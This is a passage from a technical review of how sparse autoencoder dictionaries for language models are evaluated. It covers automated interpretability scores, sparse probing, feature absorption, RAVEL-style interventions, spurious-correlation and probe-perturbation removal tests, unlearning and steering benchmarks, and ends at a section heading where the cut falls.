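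So about 6% of the readable latents had poor recall. But the test left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and those that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. These filters removed 79% of latents in dictionaries of this width. The test also defines a latent's concept by the latent's own firings. If a latent fires only on requests for help with hacking, the new passages will be about hacking too. The latent could then get a perfect sensitivity score even if someone had labelled it "harmful requests".

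Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one in some cases. Karvonen and colleagues report that automated interpretability scores generally rise with dictionary width. The wider dictionaries would therefore look better on readability alone, even though their latents missed more cases.

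### Concepts with no latent

Suppose a dictionary has a million latents with an average interpretability score of 0.85. If someone deletes all but the 100 most readable, the average could rise to 0.99 even though 99.99% of the latents are gone. Deleting a single latent barely changes the average, and raises it slightly if that latent scored below average. Automated interpretability therefore fails the test of comparing two dictionaries that differ only in one missing concept.

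Developers don't normally delete latents like this. But if a dictionary is trained with too few latents, one latent might respond to several concepts, which would make it harder to describe. This could partly explain why wider dictionaries score better. However, a low score could also come from a bad description or a weak judge, and we couldn't tell from the score which concepts were missing.

The method can also miss rare concepts that do have latents. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%. Researchers can't describe or score a latent without examples of it firing, so the average score leaves out some of the latents most likely to represent rare concepts.

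### How stable are the scores?

A single latent's score can change a lot when researchers repeat the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description for dictionaries of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Together, these factors affected the scores more than the dictionary's design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design for less than 7%.

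For three of the four scoring methods tested, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Some of Tian and colleagues' 1,347 readable latents may therefore have passed the 0.9 threshold by luck.

Average scores were steadier than the scores of individual latents. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. But the differences between dictionary designs are also small. Partly random dictionaries and dictionaries of untrained models can score highly too.

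Detection was the most stable method overall, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including rewording the description. This is in tension with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human judgements. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is unclear how far either result generalises.

### Readability and steering

If readable latents represent concepts that the model uses, amplifying one should steer the model towards that latent's concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more readable dictionaries are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored readability with SAEBench's automated test. To steer, they added a latent's direction to the model's activations as it answered a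 request. A language model then rated the answer on whether it expressed the concept, followed the request and read fluently.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more readable dictionary in every pair also steers better, 0 if this holds for half the pairs, and −1 if it never does. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more readable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520, tau was −0.22, but with only 15 dictionaries at each level, this is compatible with zero.

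Many latents barely affect the model's output, which might have hidden a stronger relationship between readability and steering. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. These latents steered much better, with the average score on Gemma-2-2B rising from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. But the correlation between steering and readability fell to 0.08, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

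Readability is therefore a poor guide to which dictionary will steer best, especially once researchers have selected the latents that steer well. But the study doesn't measure coverage. Wang and colleagues drew the 100 concepts for each steering test from the dictionary's own latents, so a missing concept would not directly lower either score.

### Finding concepts nobody listed

The strongest argument for automated interpretability is that it needs no labelled concepts, so it can examine any latent that fires often enough to supply examples. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests that rely on labels examine only a fraction of a dictionary's latents.

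This makes it useful for discovery. Few people would think to put words for going back, such as "retreat" and "regression", on a list of concepts to test. The explainer found that pattern in the text where a latent fired. A researcher can then check the description against new text, including cases that fit the description but don't make the latent fire. If the description passes, the concept can go on the list for testing other dictionaries of the same model.

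## Do concepts that people can label get latents of their own?

Some labelled concepts get latents of their own, but a classifier that uses the model's full activations usually detects a concept better than the dictionary's latents can. Even a latent that seems to match a concept may fail to fire on some examples of it. To check how well the latents capture a concept, researchers collect texts with and without it, then look for latents that distinguish the two groups. If the dictionary has no such latent, it should score lower on that concept.

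### How sparse probing works

The standard test is k-sparse probing, where k is the number of latents the classifier may use. Suppose the concept is French text. The researchers run French and non-French texts through the model, encode the activations with the SAE and average each latent over each text. They then rank the latents by how much their averages differ between the two groups:

$$D_i = \left|\,\bar{f}_i^{\text{ French}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{ other}}\,\right|$$

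They keep the k latents with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on them. This classifier converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability that the text is French. They then measure its accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on. With k = 1, the classifier can do little more than set a threshold for one latent, so high accuracy means that a single latent separates French from other text.

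SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks include identifying a person's profession from a biography, the language of a document, the programming language of some code and the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. All the dictionaries scored significantly higher than a baseline that used individual entries of the activation instead of latents. The baseline scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. But the dictionaries' scores fell within a narrow range, so the test did little to distinguish dictionary designs.

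A later version, called sae-probes, uses 113 datasets. It also adds L1 regularisation, a penalty on the classifier's weights that discourages it from relying on latents that separated the training texts by luck. Cross-validation sets the strength of this penalty, by repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both versions on a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and found sae-probes the more reliable:

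| Version | Mean accuracy, k = 1 | Mean accuracy, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| sae-probes (113 datasets) | 0.763 | 0.800 |

On the original tasks, using four extra latents raises accuracy by 13 percentage points, so for many of those concepts no single latent carries all the information the dictionary has.

### Latents against ordinary probes

An accuracy of 0.76 is hard to interpret alone. The dictionary may lack some of the concepts, the model itself may lack them, or the labels may be wrong. Researchers therefore compare it with the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation.

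The 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which made this comparison on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes mostly used 16 or 128 latents, from dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. The paper compared them with five methods that worked on the activation directly, including logistic regression and small neural networks. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

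For each dataset, the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then from those methods plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. The SAE probes had done better on the validation data than they did on the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better when the data was poor. If latents match concepts, a classifier that only has to choose among latents should need fewer examples and be less affected by flaws in the data. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these settings.

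SAE probes also often generalized worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. In one dataset, the task is to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a latent for the English words than for the concept of a living room.

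The probes normally read only the last token of each text. When the SAE probes could read every token, their win rate against ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the win rate fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read every token, so much of the gain came from the unequal comparison.

Researchers at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and probes on SAE latents did worse. The team had thought that a probe on a few good latents would be less likely than an ordinary one to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Partly because of this result,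 they lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being.

A dictionary can contain a concept even when an ordinary probe detects that concept better than the dictionary's latents do. The probe uses labels to learn a direction for the task, while the SAE learned its latents without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. For coverage, the size of the gap on each concept matters more than which method wins. If the best latent has an AUC of 0.97 and the probe 0.99, the dictionary has captured most of what the probe found. If the best latent reached only 0.64, the gap would need an explanation.

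### Lost or scattered

When an ordinary probe detects a concept but the best few latents do not, the dictionary has either lost information from the activation or scattered it over many latents. Researchers can tell which by training another ordinary probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If that probe fails, the information is lost, and if it succeeds, the information is scattered. Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with more latents, which suggests that at least some of the information was scattered.

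Scattering isn't always a fault, because a probe can find information in the activations that the model does not use, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption*. One of the 113 datasets labels headlines by whether they appeared on a newspaper's front page. A probe might predict this by combining the headline's topic, tone and names, and the model might have no single representation of front-page news for a latent to capture.

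In other cases the training method causes the scattering. One form is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Using both latents instead of one raised the probe's F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. This split does little harm, because the two latents are easy to find and together cover the concept.

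When a dictionary splits a general concept into more latents, the concept becomes harder to recognise. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The direction of each of these latents still includes the punctuation direction as a component. If the model uses that direction, the dictionary contains the information but doesn't present it as a separate concept.

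### How absorption leaves holes in a latent

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists and works most of the time. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words. If a dictionary has one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", both should fire on the word "short". But the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off.

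Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $b$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1, so that the activation on "short" is $a + b$:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" latent | $a$ | $a$ |
| Direction of the "short" latent | $b$ | $a + b$ |
| Latents that fire on "short" | both | only "short" |
| Reconstruction of "short" | $a + b$ | $a + b$ |
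| Sparsity penalty on "short", divided by λ | 2 | about 1.41 |

The encoder can switch off the general latent on "short" just by measuring $a - b$ instead of $a$, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short" and still gives 1 on other words starting with S. Both dictionaries reconstruct every S-word perfectly, but the one whose general latent stays off on "short" has a lower L0 and a lower training loss, so it would look better on the usual plot of fidelity against sparsity. Chanin and colleagues prove, for a slightly simpler penalty, that the loss keeps falling as absorption increases, provided the specific concept ever occurs.

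They confirmed this on synthetic data with four perpendicular true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The other two latents remained correct. A BatchTopK SAE showed the same pattern in a somewhat larger example. It has no sparsity penalty, but when one latent doesn't fire, a slot becomes free for another.

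Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent still fired when both features were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

One latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about 16,000 latents detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, and anyone who looked at its examples would probably label it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and it points partly in the direction that an ordinary probe uses to detect "starts with S". Its component in that direction is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

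To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and set each latent to zero in turn. Only zeroing the "short" latent had a large effect on the answer, and the effect was no longer significant when they first deleted the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore carried by a latent that nobody would label as being about spelling.

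### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this check into a score. For each letter, they train an ordinary probe and use sparse probing to find the main latents, adding another latent as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This avoids counting harmless splits, such as the one between "l" and "L", as absorption. They then take the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.

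For each of these words, they estimate how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They count a case of absorption if one latent matters much more than any other and its direction is slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of words with absorption}}{\text{number of words the ordinary probe gets right}}$$

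Every dictionary they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it varied a lot between letters.

These rates are probably underestimates, because the score leaves out partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. The score also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so changing the original word has little effect.

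SAEBench replaces the removal experiment with a calculation that works at any layer. Let $M$ be the total amount that the main latents contribute along the ordinary probe's direction, and $A$ the amount that other latents contribute. When the main latents don't account for all of the activation's component along that direction, the word's score is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the main latents contribute 2 on the word "short" and other latents contribute 6, the word's score is 0.75. The original method would not count this word, since a main latent still fires. The dictionary's score is the average over all the words that the ordinary probe gets right, with 0 for words where the main latents account for the whole component. But SAEBench's default settings count every other latent with a positive contribution, however small, so part of the score may come from chance overlaps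 between directions.

Using this measure, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased with width for every design. It increased only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, because their training requires the first latents to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which removes much of the benefit of absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. If the general latent comes early in a Matryoshka SAE and the "Lily" latent comes late, the early latents have to reconstruct "Lily" without the late one, so switching off the general latent would increase the reconstruction error.

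*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka SAEs aren't guaranteed to learn the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

First letters are convenient to test because every word has a known label, but they may exaggerate how common absorption is. Each word always has the same first letter, so any latent for a single word could absorb that letter's direction. Absorption may be less common for concepts with fewer latents for specific cases. A low absorption rate also doesn't show that a dictionary has captured the first letters. If it had lost their directions entirely, no latent could absorb them, and the rate would be close to zero.

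### Why probing barely shows the holes

Suppose a latent fires on 95% of words starting with S and on nothing else. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of S-words on which it fires and the share of other words on which it stays silent:

$$\frac{95\% + 100\%}{2} = 97.5\%$$

The F1 score is also about 97.5%, only 2.5 percentage points below that of a perfect latent. Most researchers would accept this score as proof that the dictionary has the concept.

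Whether a latent's errors matter depends on which examples it misses. Suppose a latent for requests about weapons fires on all of them except the 5% about nerve agents, which have their own latent. Its balanced accuracy could still be 97.5%, but a monitor that relied on it would miss every request about nerve agents.

SAEBench's original probing tasks are even less sensitive to such holes, because they average each latent over a whole text. If a latent fires on only 60% of French tokens but rarely on tokens in other languages, its average will still be much higher on French texts than on others, so the probe could classify the texts almost perfectly.

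Using more latents can also hide the words that the "starts with S" latent misses. With k = 2, the probe can combine that latent with the "short" latent, so the word "short" no longer counts as an error.

### Would the score fall if a concept were missing?

The probing score usually falls if the dictionary has no latent for a concept on the list. This gives probing a clear advantage over reconstruction and readability scores. Probing also doesn't depend on correct descriptions of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

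How far the score falls depends on how well other latents in the dictionary predict the same label. One of the 113 datasets labels texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop. On another dataset, the best latent for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency fired on strings of numbers and had an AUC of 0.782. These scores don't show that the dictionary represents AI authorship or the Obama years.

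A larger k makes it easier for a probe to imitate a missing latent by combining others. For example, a probe with k = 3 could detect most punctuation from latents for commas, full stops and question marks, even if the dictionary had no latent for punctuation in general. Setting k = 1 prevents this, but it also penalises a dictionary for harmless splits, such as having separate latents for "l" and "L". Comparing scores at several values of k shows how widely the information is spread across latents, but someone still has to look at the latents to tell whether a concept has been split or imitated.

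The average over all the tasks can also hide a missing concept. If accuracy on one of 113 datasets falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the average falls by less than 0.003. In Chanin's repeated runs of sae-probes, a difference of up to about 0.004 between two single runs with k = 1 could be due to chance. The fall of 30 percentage points would be obvious in that dataset's own score, so a researcher interested in coverage needs the score for each dataset.

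The main limitation is that the scores only test concepts on the list, and most available datasets cover familiar categories such as professions, languages and news topics. Deleting a latent for a concept outside the list would not change the scores unless a probe happened to rely on that latent as a proxy for a listed concept.

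## Can one concept be changed without disturbing the others?

Researchers can sometimes change one concept by editing a dictionary's latents, but the edit often fails or disturbs other concepts. Directions trained specifically for the edit usually work better. Probing can't test whether an edit will work, because a latent may fire on every French text and still have no effect on what the model writes. Intervention tests change the latents, then check the model's answers or what a probe can still read from the edited activation. If a dictionary has no latents for a concept, the concept can't be edited this way, so its score should fall.

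### How RAVEL works

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest alone. It uses facts about five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes, 23 in all. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The test uses only entities and prompts on which the model is usually right, so a failure rarely means that the model lacked the fact to begin with.

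Suppose we want the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. With an SAE, this takes five steps:

1. Run a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", through the model and encode the activation at "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. Run a base prompt, "Paris is in the country of", and encode the activation at "Paris".
3. Take the latents chosen to represent "country" and give them the values they had on Tokyo. Leave every other latent at its Paris value.
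4. Decode the result, put it in place of the Paris activation and let the model finish the sentence. The edit succeeds if the model answers "Japan".
5. Make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". This time the right answer is still "French".

If $L$ is the set of latents chosen for "country", the edited latent activations are

$$\tilde{f}_i = \begin{cases} f_i^{\,\text{Tokyo}} & \text{if } i \in L \\ f_i^{\,\text{Paris}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

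Huang and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It improves on setting a latent to an arbitrary large number because it gives each latent a value that the latent takes on real text.

Two scores describe the result. Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. Isolation is the share of answers about the other attributes that keep the base's value, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their average:

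$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}}{2}$$

If the country changes as intended in 70% of swaps, while the language stays the same in 80% and the continent in 60%, then Cause, Isolation and Disentangle are all 0.7.

This test is slightly odd because, for a perfect score, the model's outputs have to place Paris in Japan and also in Europe. If the model infers the continent from the country, the Isolation score will fall even when the dictionary has separate latents for both. Huang and colleagues also found it hard to separate country from language, and latitude from longitude, with all five supervised methods they tried. The Paris example is therefore one of the harder cases, and failing it may reflect how the model stores the facts rather than a gap in the dictionary.

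### Why a useless edit scores about 0.5

Averaging Cause and Isolation gives half marks to edits that separate nothing:

| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replace everything about Paris with Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change only the country | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The useful range of scores therefore starts at about 0.5, so a published score of 0.55 is only slightly above the baseline. The baseline is lower if the model sometimes answers wrongly without any edit, and higher if the test includes pairs that share the target attribute, such as two cities on the same continent, because the right answer then stays the same.

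### The first results, from 2024

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Meta's open model Llama2-7B. They trained a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the entities. To find the latents for an attribute, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents and kept the latents with large weights.

The strongest competitor was a supervised method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS). It learns a few directions for each attribute by making swaps during training and adjusting the directions until the target answer changes and the others don't. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $W$, perpendicular and of length 1, the edited activation is

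$$\tilde{x} = x^{\,\text{Paris}} - W^\top W x^{\,\text{Paris}} + W^\top W x^{\,\text{Tokyo}}$$

This edit replaces the part of the Paris activation that lies along the learned directions with the corresponding part of the Tokyo activation. Unlike an SAE edit, it introduces no reconstruction error.

On entities absent from the training data, MDAS scored 60.1% and the SAE scored 48.6%. On new prompts about entities in the training data, MDAS scored 65.6% and the SAE scored 46.8%. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%. Llama2-7B answered roughly 95% of the selected prompts correctly without any edit, so changing nothing would have scored about 48%. On average, the SAE did no better than not editing the model.

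The separate scores for cities that were new to the methods show what went wrong:

| Target attribute | SAE: Cause | SAE: Isolation | SAE: Disentangle | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Isolation | MDAS: Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70% | 40% | 55% | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| Continent | 15% | 83% | 49% | 69% | 92% | 81% |
| Language | 5% | 92% | 48% | 52% | 86% | 69% |

The SAE edits for language hardly ever changed the language. The edits for country usually changed the country, but they disturbed the other attributes more often than not. The averages, 48% and 55%, are similar and don't show this difference.

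The comparison was also hard on the SAE. MDAS learned from the swaps themselves, while the classifier may have picked latents that predict a city's language but have little effect on the model's answers. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed that handicap by learning from the swaps which latents to change. They gave each latent a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

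$$\tilde{f}_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i^{\,\text{Paris}} + m_i\, f_i^{\,\text{Tokyo}}$$

At first the mask mixes the two values, so ordinary gradient training can adjust it. As training goes on, every $m_i$ is pushed towards 0 or 1, so each latent ends up either swapped or left alone.

"Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small" tested whether four publicly available SAEs could be used to change a city's country without changing its continent, and vice versa, for 40 cities. A learned mask selected which SAE features to change. The baseline was the same kind of mask over the model's neurons, and the ceiling was distributed alignment search. Distributed alignment search scored about 95% in the first seven layers, and the neurons scored about 70%. Only one SAE, a TopK design from OpenAI, matched the neurons, and none came close to the ceiling.

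Even the 70% may be almost no evidence of success, because the test used all 1,600 pairs of the 40 cities, including pairs on the same continent. If 45% of the pairs shared a continent, an edit that changed nothing would score about 72% when the target was the continent. In layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent, which is close to swapping all of them in the first case and none in the second.

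Some of the SAEs failed simply because they reconstructed the model's activations poorly. In layer 1, even without a swap, the model lost about half of its knowledge of these cities with one dictionary's reconstructions and nearly all of it with another's. A low score can therefore come from a bad reconstruction, whatever the latents represent.

The high ceiling suggests that GPT-2 small stores the two facts along separable directions, so a better dictionary could have separated them. But the same 40 cities appeared in the training and test pairs, which may have made the ceiling easier to reach.

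### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues also learn a mask over latents. They train it on 7,000 swaps, half for Cause and half for Isolation, and test it on 3,000 others. The six attributes are the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, so the useful range is roughly 0.5 to 0.87.

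Most dictionaries score in the bottom half of the range from 0.5 to 0.87. Ghosh and colleagues report scores from 0.484 to 0.683 for 24 dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B, each trained on 500 million tokens. At a width of 16,384 and an L0 of about 80, BatchTopK scored 0.573, JumpReLU 0.572 and Matryoshka 0.560. The BatchTopK score is only about a fifth of the way up the range.

The best score, 0.683, came from a ReLU dictionary with an L0 of about 1,920, which is hardly sparse given that Gemma-2-2B's activations have only 2,304 entries. Karvonen and colleagues also found that RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, and suggest that very sparse dictionaries have to combine several concepts in each active latent. In their comparison, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest at the usual levels of sparsity. In the tables from Ghosh and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs' lead over BatchTopK is small at a width of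 65,536 and absent at 16,384.

Scores can also fall below 0.5, as with one ReLU dictionary that was trained on only 5 million tokens and scored 0.374. SAEBench feeds the model the edited reconstruction without adding back what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so a poor dictionary can lose facts even if the mask swaps nothing. Ghosh and colleagues also list scores of 0.487 to 0.500 for dictionaries of Pythia-160M, which would suggest that the edits are useless. But they say that SAEBench supports this test only for Gemma models, so those scores are weak evidence about Pythia's dictionaries.

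RAVEL's mask can select any number of latents, so a dictionary that spread "country" over hundreds of them could still score well. That dictionary would fail a definition of coverage that requires a small group of latents.

### Why removing a concept is harder than steering with it

Suppose five latents carry information about gender, and each contributes 2 units along the direction that a gender probe measures, for a total of 10. To steer the model, a researcher can raise one latent's contribution from 2 to 12, which doubles the total to 20. Setting that latent to zero instead leaves 8 units, and the probe will probably still detect gender. To remove the gender information, the researcher must find nearly all of the latents that carry it.

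Karvonen and colleagues built two tests on this idea. Both set a group of latents $L$ to zero and then add the SAE's reconstruction error back. This is the same as subtracting those latents from the original activation:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i\, d_i$$

Anything the subtraction misses stays in $x'$. For example, because of feature absorption, removing a general latent for female words would not remove the gender of "Lily" if that name had its own latent. If the dictionary has no latent for gender, the information is in the reconstruction error, and removing latents can't remove it.

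The tests remove between 5 and 500 latents. The main results use 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

For Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Karvonen and colleagues first train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier picks up gender as well as profession, so it does badly on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

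They then train a separate probe for gender, find the latents that contribute most to it, and remove them. If those latents carry gender and nothing else, the classifier has to rely on profession and its accuracy on the balanced set rises:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{removed}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the score is $14/35 = 0.4$, meaning the removal closed 40% of the gap between the biased and clean accuracies. If the removed latents also carried information about profession and accuracy fell to 53%, the score would be −0.2.

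The full test uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the unwanted signal.

In the tables from Ghosh and colleagues, Matryoshka dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.35 to 0.46, and the other designs scored 0.15 to 0.35. Widening the BatchTopK dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, with an L0 of about 80, lowered its score from 0.354 to 0.261. We would expect this if the wider dictionary spread the unwanted concept over more latents.

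On Pythia-160M, several scores were negative, down to −0.386. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent concepts such as professions less robustly. If so, some of these failures come from the model rather than the dictionary.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) doesn't need a biased dataset. The researchers train one probe for each class, such as accountant, architect and dentist. They remove the latents most important for one class and see how far each probe's accuracy drops. Let $\Delta_{i,j}$ be the drop in the probe for class $j$ after removing the latents for class $i$. Then

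$$\text{TPP} = \text{mean}_{\,i=j}\,\Delta_{i,j} - \text{mean}_{\,i\neq j}\,\Delta_{i,j}$$

Suppose all three probes start at 95% accuracy:

| Latents removed | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 75% | 94% | 93% |
| Architect | 93% | 85% | 95% |
| Dentist | 95% | 94% | 65% |

The targeted probes drop by 20, 10 and 30 percentage points, an average of 20. The other probes drop by an average of 1 point, so TPP is 0.19. If half of the test texts belong to the class, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best possible score in this example would be 0.45.

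Measured scores are mostly much lower. For the same Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, Ghosh and colleagues report 0.09 to 0.20 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.01 to 0.11 for the rest. A score of 0.02 means that deleting the 20 latents most important for a profession or product category reduced the accuracy of that class's probe by two percentage points more than it reduced the accuracy of the other probes. If the probe still works after the deletion, most of the information it uses is in other latents or in the reconstruction error.

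The dictionary may have a very good latent for dentists and still get a low TPP score, because a probe can also guess the profession from dozens of other latents for teeth, clinics and patients. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether the dictionary lacks a latent for the concept or has one along with many related latents that help to predict it.

### Unlearning

SAEBench also tests whether suppressing latents can make a model unable to answer questions about dangerous biology. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that fire often on text about the subject but rarely on ordinary Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents fires, they set it to a large negative value. They try several settings, discard any that lower the model's accuracy below 99% on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, and keep the one that most reduces its accuracy on the biology questions.

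This is closer to steering than to removal. A strong push in the wrong direction could make the model fail biology questions even if the dictionary represents only part of the subject. The results are also erratic, with scores in the tables from Ghosh and colleagues ranging from 0.006 to 0.308 across the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens. Two JumpReLU dictionaries with nearly the same L0 differed only in width but scored 0.019 and 0.308. Scores also depend on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues found scores near zero for the latest layers they tested in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whatever the width.

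### Steering against simple baselines

One good latent may be enough for steering, but *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steered models better than SAEs. The benchmark tests open-ended writing, not single facts. For example, a language model given one of its prompts must carry out an instruction and work a chosen concept into the response.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they used labelled data to choose and describe latents, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. They also found that very sparse dictionaries may not be necessary for this kind of steering.

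If choosing and labelling latents better closes most of the gap, many of the useful latents were already in the dictionaries, and the original scores partly measured how well researchers could find them. However, the rebuttal's approach loses one advantage of SAEs, which is that they don't need labelled examples. A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept could use them to train a steering direction directly.

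A poor steering score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is missing a concept. A good score shows that some latent pushes the model towards the concept, but not that the dictionary captures the whole concept. A latent that fired on only a tenth of French text might still make the model write French when someone increased its activation.

### How far a missing concept lowers the scores

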